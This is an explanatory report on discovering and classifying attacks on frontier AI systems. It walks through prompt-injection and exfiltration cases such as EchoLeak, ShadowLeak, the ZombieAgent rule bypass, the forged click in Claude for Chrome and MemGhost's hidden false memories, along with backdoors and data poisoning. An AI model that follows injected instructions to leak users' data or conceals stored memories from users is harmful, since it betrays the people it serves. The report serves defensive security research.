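# Finding new attacks on frontier AI systems before adversaries use them

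## The parts of a frontier AI system and the ways they are attacked

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI products of their time. They include chatbots, coding tools and agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that its developer has tuned by training. The system also includes safeguards against harmful use, the tools and data the model can reach, and the accounts and machines that run it. A vulnerability is a weakness anywhere in the system that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers search for unreported vulnerabilities so that the owner can fix them before an adversary finds them.

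The example here is an assistant that reads a user's email and can act in a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a product, a browser agent that views pages, clicks and types much as its user would. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that existing classifications sort attacks by type and leave out which component is weak, so this section goes through the assistant part by part.

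### The model and its safeguards

An attacker may want forbidden output from the model itself, such as help with a crime. The usual method is a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) explains why handwritten jailbreaks work. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, such as an unusual encoding.

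An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that an attacker has altered to make the model err or produce an output the attacker wants. Attackers traditionally build one by computing gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. This usually requires access to the model's weights. Simpler methods can work as well. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when Microsoft's testers wrote the instructions over an image.

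Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Developers collect text from across the web, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy lapsed domains that a training dataset still lists and fill them with new content. One possible result is a backdoor, a phrase that works as a jailbreak for any request that includes it.

Attackers may also want the model's weights. In model extraction, an attacker sends the model carefully chosen queries and works out its internals from the answers. In the examples NIST gives from commercial language models, extraction recovered only part of the model (the width of its internal layers, and one layer's parameters up to symmetries), so someone who wants the whole model has reason to attack the machines that store it. Having the weights makes further attacks easier, because the attacker can then compute gradients freely.

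Safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that scan inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. For agents, OpenAI adds link checks, sandboxing (running the agent's actions in an isolated environment) and asking the user to confirm consequential steps. Attackers usually bypass safeguards as a step toward another goal. NIST warns that classifiers can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor, so the two layers together can give less protection than two independent ones would.

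### Tools, permissions and memory

Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, report that most AI security problems appear only once a model sits inside a product and can act or reach sensitive data. The email assistant can do both. It can open the mailbox, follow links and send messages using permissions the user granted, and an attacker who controls it can use all of those permissions.

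The usual attack here is indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the model will read. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to get text to the assistant, such as emailing the user. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, the user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, and one message contains instructions to forward tax documents to a stranger.

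Researchers at the firm Aim Security showed in January 2025 that something close to this worked on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the steps:

1. The attacker's email read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
2. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal files.
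3. Following the email, Copilot placed confidential details inside the address of an image in its answer, in a link format that Microsoft's filter missed.
4. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft service that the security policy trusted, and the details went out with the request.

The attack worked without the employee clicking anything. It was an attack chain, which uses several weaknesses in sequence to reach a result that none gives alone. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. It did work on a real product, but researchers are the only people known to have used it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports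 that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. In that attack, the stolen data could leave from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's own security software would not detect it.

Stored memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that handles complaints and saves what it learns. A poisoned attachment causes the agent to save a false rule that refunds of a certain kind need no review, and the agent then applies that rule to every later complaint involving such a refund. Similarly, an email assistant with a memory could store a false payment address in March and use it in June. Long tasks have a related weakness, since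 an agent may check a permission at the first step and act on it at the fifth, after the user has withdrawn it.

### Serving software, accounts and suppliers

The attacks described so far go through the model. The rest of the system is infrastructure, and most attacks on it are also used against systems without language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a hybrid attack surface that combines model failures with ordinary software and supply-chain flaws. Chu offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. For example, an email classifier does not protect a server that somebody left open. Many attacks, including EchoLeak, involve more than one layer, so the proof does not cover them.

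Serving software loads the model and answers requests. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) lists what an attacker gains from a server that requires no login: free use of expensive processors, a copy of the model, or the chance to replace it with a poisoned one. Some flaws are in how the server sends its answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an attack on GPT-4 and Copilot that inferred the content of encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces they were sent in. Because the model played no part in this flaw, it could be fixed only by changing how replies are sent.

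Cloud accounts store the model weights and customers' data, and the company is billed for whatever is run on them. Attackers usually get in with stolen credentials. *Securing the AI Agent* gives the example of a configuration file, exposed on the web by mistake, that contains API keys, which programs use like passwords to access a paid AI service. A thief with these keys can run up charges or map the company's internal AI systems.

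Developers get some of their code and components from libraries and outside suppliers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a shop that embeds another company's chatbot in its website. An attacker who compromises the chatbot's code gets the details and conversations of logged-in customers. A supplier can also deliver a poisoned model. NIST reports that researchers have built backdoors that survive later safety training.

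In Microsoft's own testing, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined an AI service that processed video with an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used media library. The old version contained a vulnerability that let an uploaded file make the server send requests into the company's internal network. An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability, in this case a specially made video file. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case the newer version of FFmpeg. The service installed the patch and also cut the component off from the network in case it had further flaws. Since a secure version already existed, the vulnerability was an n-day, one that has been disclosed but not yet fixed on every affected system. If an attacker had found it before anyone who could fix it knew about it, it would have been a zero-day, with no patch available when it was first used.

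### Why a model is harder to patch

These terms fit models less well, partly because a model receives instructions and data in the same input. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as a single sequence of text.

SQL injection is an older version of this problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. NIST notes the similarity to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C agrees that the two look similar at first, but says it is dangerous to base defences on the comparison. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model predicts the next token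 (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and doesn't receive data separately from instructions. Training the model and marking untrusted text can make it less likely to follow instructions in that text, but David C doubts that these measures will ever rule it out.

The resulting advice is to limit what a deceived assistant can do. While it processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party would get. Under this rule, the email assistant could not send mail or use the browser after reading a message from outside. That would make it much safer, but it could no longer do a good part of its job.

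The other difference is that the same input can give different outputs. The FFmpeg exploit either works on a given version or does not. A prompt injection may succeed once and then fail with nothing changed, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. If an injection works once in fifty attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten tests will all fail about 82% of the time. A tester could easily miss the problem, while an attacker could send the email to thousands of people and expect some of the injections to work.

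Fixing a model usually makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't remove the weakness. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often repair ordinary software, while many well-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix. They note that some conventional flaws also lack a general patch, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. OpenAI, for example, found a new class of prompt injections against its Atlas agent, trained a new version of the agent against them and strengthened the surrounding safeguards, but it still expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

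### Red teams and benchmarks

A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Google's team, as Fabian and Rosenblatt describe it, starts each exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out a route to that goal. Under its rules of engagement, the team attacks only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, may not bribe or threaten anyone, uses invented accounts in place of real customer data, and logs everything it does. The defenders later compare that log with what they noticed.

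In 2023, *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defined red teaming to include data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's outputs. Published work has been narrower. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about traditional cybersecurity red teams. In every AI paper the team exploited an AI component, and none reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. No team in the cybersecurity papers exploited an AI component. Real attackers go after the weakest part of a system, whether it is an AI component or ordinary software, so this evidence suggests that neither kind of team was imitating them well.

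A benchmark is a fixed set of known attacks or harmful requests that testers run against a model to get a score. For example, AgentDojo measures how often instructions hidden in the data that tools return can hijack an agent. Because testers run the same set against every model, they can compare the scores, which they can seldom do with a red team's findings. But the set contains only what somebody has already thought of. The email assistant could resist every injection in the set and still be hijacked by a new one that an attacker writes specifically for it.

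Problems that people find by hand can be turned into automated tests. When Microsoft prepared Bing Chat, its first product with GPT-4, more than 20 specialists probed the model by itself, and more than 50 later probed the application in weekly rounds. The later group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones. Microsoft used the examples as seeds for large measurement sets, which could be run automatically and repeatedly.

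### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

To decide whether a red team's finding is new, others must first be able to compare it with what they already know. Bullwinkel and colleagues break each attack into the system, the actor, the tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness and the impact. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as reconnaissance; a technique is the method used at that stage; and a procedure is the list of steps that reproduces it. Where they can, they take the labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who sets off a harmful failure by accident.

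The table applies the scheme to Microsoft's own example of an email assistant and to the FFmpeg case.

| | Email assistant | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's email | AI application that processes uploaded video |
| Actor | Scammer | Hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection | Scanning for services, attacking one open to the public, raising privileges |
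| Procedure | Send an email with hidden instructions to show a malicious link | Upload a specially made video file and read the service's response |
| Weakness | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | Outdated FFmpeg |
| Impact | The user clicks, and loses data or installs malware | Access to internal resources |

Testers need not work through the entries in order. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with an impact and working back to the ways an adversary could cause it, because a search that starts with a favourite technique may only find an attack that harms nobody.

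Giving the assistant a browser changes the bottom of the first column but not the weakness. OpenAI demonstrated an attack in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The summarising assistant could do harm only if its user clicked a link, whereas the Atlas agent did so without a click.

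## Deciding whether an attack is new

Researchers, developers and journalists often mean different things when they call an attack new. When OpenAI claims that its automated attacker found new strategies, it could mean that OpenAI had not seen them before, that nobody had published them, or that no criminal had used them. The claim also doesn't specify which part of the attack was new. It helps to ask "new to whom?" and "new in what?" separately, because how fast the developer must act depends mostly on who already knows about the attack, and what kind of fix will work depends mostly on which part is new.

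### New to whom

The developer may already know about a flaw. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the firm Zenity presented attacks on AI browsers and browser assistants from five companies. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, Google was the only one of the five to patch everything Zenity reported to it. The others said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before. But a known flaw that the developer hasn't fixed exposes users as much as a new one.

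An attack can also surprise a developer after it has been published. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

What adversaries know is hardest to establish because they don't publish, but evidence sometimes turns up. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email. In February 2026 they described more than 50 attempts by 31 real companies to plant instructions in the long-term memory of AI assistants. Without evidence like this, defenders can say only that they don't know of anyone using the attack.

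A published attack that still works is usually more urgent than a new one, because anyone can copy it. If only the finder and the developer know about an attack, the developer has some time to repair the system quietly. The worst case is an attack that adversaries are using and the developer hasn't heard of. The developer may then have to switch off a feature or withdraw permissions while it works on a fix.

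### New in what

Sometimes only an attack's wording is new, and the same instructions in other words are still the same attack. Zenity got hidden instructions past the filters in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which OpenAI has since said it will retire. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that those filters caught only English-language threats.

Sometimes only the target of an attack is new. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists attacks that the researcher Johann Rehberger published in August 2025 against agents from several vendors, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules. Rehberger had already used one of these attacks against a different Anthropic product in October 2024.

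An attacker can also find a new technique for one step, or combine known steps, as in EchoLeak. The rarest discovery is probably a new weakness, a previously unrecognised condition in the system that makes attacks possible.

| What is new | What usually follows for the fix |
|---|---|
| Wording | Add the new examples to training and filters, and expect more variants |
| Target | Carry over a fix that worked elsewhere, and check similar products |
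| Technique | Find out whether the earlier fix removed the weakness or only blocked one method |
| Combination | Break the step that is easiest to break, then examine the others separately |
| Weakness | Change the design or the permissions, and look for other attacks that use it |

### A procedure for checking

The tester first reduces the attack to its essential steps by removing or replacing one part at a time and running the attack again. Each change is tested several times because a model's output varies. If the attack works just as well without an elaborate cover story, the cover story isn't essential. The remaining steps should make sense without product names. For example, a stranger's text reaches the agent, which then collects private data and sends it out.

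The next task is to search public records for those steps. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is the place to check whether somebody has described the technique under another name. Each CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record gives a number to a particular flaw in a particular product. Papers and security firms' reports cover some of the attacks missing from both, but finding no match does little to show that the attack is new. One of Rehberger's attacks on GitHub Copilot has a CVE number, but The Hacker News (2026) found none for two flaws in Anthropic's browser assistant that the company had known about for almost eight weeks.

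The tester then tries both attacks on the current version, starting with the older one, which the existing fix was meant to stop. If the older attack still works, the fix is missing or broken, and the newer one's success doesn't show that the attack is new. If only the newer attack works, the tester has found a bypass. If both fail, the finding adds little for this product, though it may matter for another product that lacks the fix.

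The last step is to name the weakness as a condition that the developer could remove. Two attacks share a weakness if removing one condition would stop both. The description should be the narrowest one that covers both attacks. For example, "the agent reads email" is too broad because it covers many attacks, but the developer could remove that condition only by giving up the product.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

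The security firm Radware found both of these attacks on ChatGPT, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how they worked. In ShadowLeak, the attacker sent an email with commands in white-on-white or microscopic text, which the user wouldn't notice. When ChatGPT's research agent went through the inbox, it followed the commands by adding private data to the end of a web address the attacker controlled and opening that address. The attacker could then read the data from the request.

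OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could open a link only exactly as it had received it, even if explicitly told to add something.

Zvika Babo of Radware got around this rule with ZombieAgent. The attacker's email now supplied a set of complete URLs, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching URLs in order. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered a URL. Babo reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

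ChatGPT sends each character by requesting one of 37 addresses, which stand for the 26 letters, ten digits and a space. Each request can carry up to log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits. ShadowLeak could put a whole message into one request, while ZombieAgent needs 30 requests for a message of 30 characters. ZombieAgent is slower and gives monitoring software more to detect, but the attacker gets the same data.

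The two attacks share every step except the last, where ShadowLeak builds an address and ZombieAgent selects one. The rule stopped ShadowLeak but not ZombieAgent, so ZombieAgent was a real bypass, and OpenAI had as much reason to hurry as with an original attack. The idea of leaking data through a permitted action was already public. Willison describes an August 2025 attack on Claude Code that leaked data through network commands the tool could run without user approval.

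The narrowest weakness that covers both Radware attacks is that a stranger can use text to control which outside addresses the agent contacts while it has access to private data. ZombieAgent therefore exploits the old weakness by a new route. OpenAI's rule controlled how the agent formed an address but still let it choose between addresses. To stop both attacks, a developer has to take that choice away, for example by letting the agent open only approved sites once it has read mail from outside. The agent then can't follow most links in an email. The list of approved sites also needs care, because in EchoLeak the data left through a service that Microsoft's policy allowed.

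BeyondMachines describes a variant of Radware's ZombieAgent attack in which a shared document gets ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory and carry them out before every later query. Restricting web addresses would limit what data an attacker could steal but leave the instructions in memory, so this variant needs to be checked for novelty separately.

### Four findings from July 2026

Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported on 20 July that four teams had broken AI agents in four ways within about ten days, all through the same flaw. A Russian summary, Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), identifies the flaw as the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out.

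#### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act in the user's logged-in accounts. In spring 2026, the browser security firm LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai page, including scripts that another extension had put there. This flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May that added permission prompts, but AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that LayerX bypassed it within three hours. Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

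The firm Manifold Security then showed that another extension could start those tasks by faking a click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user still has to approve the task by default, but in a mode called "Act without asking", tasks run silently.

The Hacker News reports that Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic was right that the weakness was old. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the earlier fix changed which requests outsiders could make, but still let the same outsiders make them. However, the attack worked on the version current in July, so Anthropic's knowledge of the weakness had not made users any safer.

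Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection, which seems wrong, since the attacker supplies no instructions and only picks from tasks that Anthropic wrote. The attack works whichever Claude model is running, and Manifold's proposed fix is a one-line check for real clicks. A developer who relied on Manifold's label might retrain a model that isn't at fault.

#### False memories planted by email

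*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MemGhost, an attack that uses a single email to give a personal agent a false memory. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the memory, does not tell the user, and acts on it in a later session. Across 56 test cases it succeeded 87.5% of the time on the OpenClaw agent with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6.

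The idea of planting memories predated MemGhost, the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers at Princeton University had already published work on it, and the 31 companies in Microsoft's review were doing something similar. Zhang and colleagues added concealment. They also trained an attacker model on their own imitation of an agent, so that it could write the email without feedback from the victim's agent. They compared MemGhost with seven other attacks, none of which could reliably carry out the whole attack. MemGhost also remained effective against the input-level, model-level and system-level defences they tried.

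MemGhost is a new technique and a new combination, but it exploits the known weakness that agents save unverified content and later rely on it. Better filters might lower its success rate. As a more robust defense, the article from Princeton University recommends that critical actions such as money transfers never depend on memory alone.

#### A cheap backdoor in an open-weight model

Katie Paxton-Fear, of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security firm Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten training examples were enough to make it reliably write code that attackers could use to run their own commands. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

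Others had already done similar work. An earlier blog post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, describes training a coding model to add a malicious script to web pages, using fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Anthropic had also studied backdoors caused by a small number of poisoned documents, which *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* puts at a few hundred for both small and large models. Paxton-Fear's main addition seems to be showing that as few as ten examples can be enough. Her count isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because she retrained a finished model, while Anthropic's documents were part of a model's initial training.

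*Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an existing defence, a Microsoft scanner that searches a model for trigger phrases that change its behaviour. The scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same output. It may find little in Paxton-Fear's model if that model writes vulnerable code without a trigger. Running the scanner on her model would show whether this defence covers the attack.

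#### Connectors that change after approval

The last of the four, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, describes a weakness rather than an attack. It tracked connectors, which link the two assistants to services such as Slack and Dropbox, from mid-May to the end of June. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed. 21 read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete content, and 283 began inserting instructions into the model's context. Users rarely received a notice or a new request for consent. Many of the changes were probably ordinary product updates. PromptArmor also sells monitoring for such changes. The weakness is that a user's approval still applies after a connector changes, and the obvious fix is to ask again whenever its permissions grow.

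#### One flaw or four?

The lethal trifecta describes ShadowLeak well but fits some of the July findings better than others. The forged click doesn't require the model to read anything from the attacker. MemGhost can do harm without sending data out, for example by making an agent give bad advice. The poisoned model does damage when somebody runs the code it wrote, and needs no private data. The connectors fit best, because an update can supply whichever of the three elements was missing.

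No single change would stop all four attacks. Stopping one requires a check for real clicks, stopping another requires limits on what memory can authorise, and stopping the others requires vetted models and renewed consent. Constantin was therefore describing four flaws by the test of the narrowest weakness, although a broader description could cover them all, for instance that each system accepts something without checking where it came from.

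### Whether "zero-day" applies to models

The press uses "zero-day" loosely. *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) uses the term for a flaw that Meta had already heard about but not yet patched. In its stricter sense, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, the term works well for ordinary software errors such as the missing click check, but less well for models.

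The general weakness behind prompt injection is public knowledge, but a particular email that defeats today's safeguards may be known only to its author. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording the two separately, as ordinary security does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of weakness, and CVE records list individual cases. Under this scheme, prompt injection is the class, and ZombieAgent is a case within it that was a zero-day until Babo reported it. The scheme is less helpful when attacks differ only in wording. An attacker can produce thousands of variants of a jailbreak by changing a few sentences, and recording each one separately would be of little use.

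It is also hard to say when a zero-day in a model ends, because retraining usually lowers an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. If the rate falls from 20% to 1%, one developer might call the flaw fixed and another might not. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* quotes a notice for ChatGPT agent that warns users its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". Developers would give more information by publishing the success rate before and after a change than by calling the problem fixed.

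*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes implementation bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change. This is another reason to follow David C's advice to limit what a deceived agent can do.

The term "zero-day" also implies that a single owner is responsible for the fix, but one attack may work on several companies' products. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX got a range of AI browsers, including Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards. Zenity found that a malicious website could fill the browsing history of every AI browser it tested with pages the user had never chosen to visit. The assistant might then describe those visits as the user's habits. If one developer learns of such an attack before the others, it is still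 a zero-day for the others. A useful report therefore lists which developers know about the attack and which versions it works on.

### Should AI red teaming be a branch of cyber red teaming?

Sinha and colleagues argue that it should, because attackers will use either kind of weakness. They also note that components that are safe separately can be vulnerable together, so a team that tests only the model will miss some attacks.

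The rest of their case is practical. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, methods for modelling attackers, disclosure procedures and shared tools, and extending these should be faster and cheaper than starting again. The field has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Besides Spectre, it has had to live with flaws in the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol is inherently insecure and too entrenched to replace, so defenders block the exploits they know about and add safeguards that make attacks require more resources.

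Opponents say that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate disclosure centres and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and worry that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that the vulnerabilities don't differ in kind, even if the systems do, because attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software.

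The way attackers choose a route is a good reason to test the whole system together, but it has little bearing on whether a process built around a specific flaw, product and patch can handle an injection that works 1% of the time on five companies' models. Some harms from AI, such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, also involve no attacker, and Sinha and colleagues agree that these fall outside the usual scope of cybersecurity.

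The recent cases support using a combined team for testing. Babo needed to know both how web requests carry data and how to redirect a model, and a specialist in jailbreaks could easily have missed the forged click. The opponents have a stronger point about how to record and fix what the team finds. Sinha and colleagues accept part of it, since they recommend randomised tests, longer disclosure periods where necessary, and separate records for classes and individual cases.

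## What motivated attackers exploit, and where to look first

A team with skills in both AI and ordinary software still has to decide where to start. Many practitioners rely on the claim that motivated attackers more often exploit the software, accounts and suppliers around a model than invent new attacks on the model itself. If that's right, testers should begin with leaked passwords and unpatched servers. The claim is based partly on forecasts, partly on red teams' experience and partly on records of real attacks, which deserve different amounts of trust.

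### Where the claim comes from

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, Google's *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) predicted that most attacks on real AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats, but added that language models also bring new vulnerabilities that need new defences. Google already had another red team for ordinary threats, so the attacks Fabian and Crisp picked out as most realistic for its AI red team to practise were mostly attacks on models, such as prompt attacks, backdoors and data poisoning.

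The best-known version of the claim comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers study powerful algorithmic attacks while actual attackers use simple tactics. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already pointed out that adversarial examples are only one of the methods open to an attacker. Apruzzese and his co-authors looked for evidence after a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

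Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company then gave them data from its working phishing detector, which used deep learning to judge web pages. In a 2023 talk on their paper, they said the detector had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone, so human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the others and found tricks that attackers had known for decades, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

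This sample could easily have missed a sophisticated attack. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, and an attacker who computed gradients well might produce a page that the detector passed with high confidence. The researchers ended their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Later papers have repeated the finding without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it takes this claim from Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds a good reason to expect the finding to hold for such detectors: an outsider can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query the detector.

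The phishing study is evidence that attackers prefer simple methods to inventing new ones, but people often conclude more from it than that. It doesn't show whether attackers prefer targeting infrastructure to targeting models, because stretching a logo to fool a classifier is itself a simple attack on a model.

Microsoft's experience has the same limitation. After testing more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They also noticed that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than the computed strings researchers have studied. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. A second injection made the product write a script that called those functions, and running the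 script gave the testers private user data. They wrote every prompt by hand, and much of the attack went through the model. Testers also choose their own methods, so their successes can't show how often criminals use the same ones.

### The attacker's sums

The economic argument is that an attacker compares the available paths and takes the one with the highest value of

p·V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost. The cost includes tools, people's time and the risk of getting caught.

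Suppose an attacker wants the contents of one company mailbox. They could buy a stolen login, or they could invent a prompt injection that gets past all of the company's email assistant's current safeguards. The numbers below are invented.

| | Stolen login | New prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 40% |
| Value of the mailbox (V) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost (c) | $200 | $60,000 |
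| p·V − c | $1,800 | −$52,000 |

The new injection works four times as often, and the attacker still loses $52,000 on it. Several changes would reverse the choice:

- **A more valuable target.** The injection becomes the better choice if the mailbox is worth more than about $199,000. A spy agency might value a minister's mail that highly.
- **Reuse.** Suppose the attacker can use the same injection on other mailboxes for $100 each. The injection then earns 7,900n − 60,000 dollars from n mailboxes, against 1,800n for stolen logins, so it wins from the tenth mailbox onwards. If the developer fixes the flaw after the fifth, the attacker has lost $20,500.
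- **Cheaper invention.** The injection wins if it costs less than $6,200 to develop.

Making logins harder to steal doesn't have the same effect. If better login security cuts the chance of success from 10% to 1%, the attacker earns nothing from the stolen login but would still lose $52,000 on the injection. The attacker would probably look for a different path or victim.

One such path is to copy a published injection. If it works 2% of the time and costs $5 to send, the attacker earns $395 on average. That is less than they would earn from the stolen login, but they can try both. Fabian and Crisp give the example of a phisher who adds an invisible paragraph telling an AI spam filter that the email is legitimate. If the filter ignores the paragraph, the phisher has lost nothing. So, by the economic argument, we should expect many stolen logins, many cheap prompt attacks and few newly invented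 attacks.

Real values of c are hard to find. Researchers usually count the queries an attack sends to the model, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers from the four leading security conferences that dealt with attacking or defending machine learning. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured people's time.

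Deployed systems can also make it hard for attackers to experiment. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attackers who send large numbers of queries. The system doesn't return its result immediately, so an attacker learns little from each attempt.

### What real attackers did in 2025 and 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that it has evidence attackers have used. The list now regularly includes vulnerabilities in software for building and running AI products.

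Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting components on a screen. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that CISA first warned of attacks on it in May 2025. In March 2026 Langflow's maintainers disclosed another flaw, which let anyone run code on an exposed server with a single web request and no login. Attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later, and after 24 hours they began collecting files likely to contain passwords and keys. Nobody had published a working exploit. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), the attackers built their own from the description in the security advisory.

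The security firm CrowdSec counted six Langflow flaws on CISA's list in late August. Its *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes another that wasn't on the list, although 275 internet addresses had sent requests matching an attack on it in under two weeks. These requests suggest that the list is incomplete, though they don't mean that anyone broke in.

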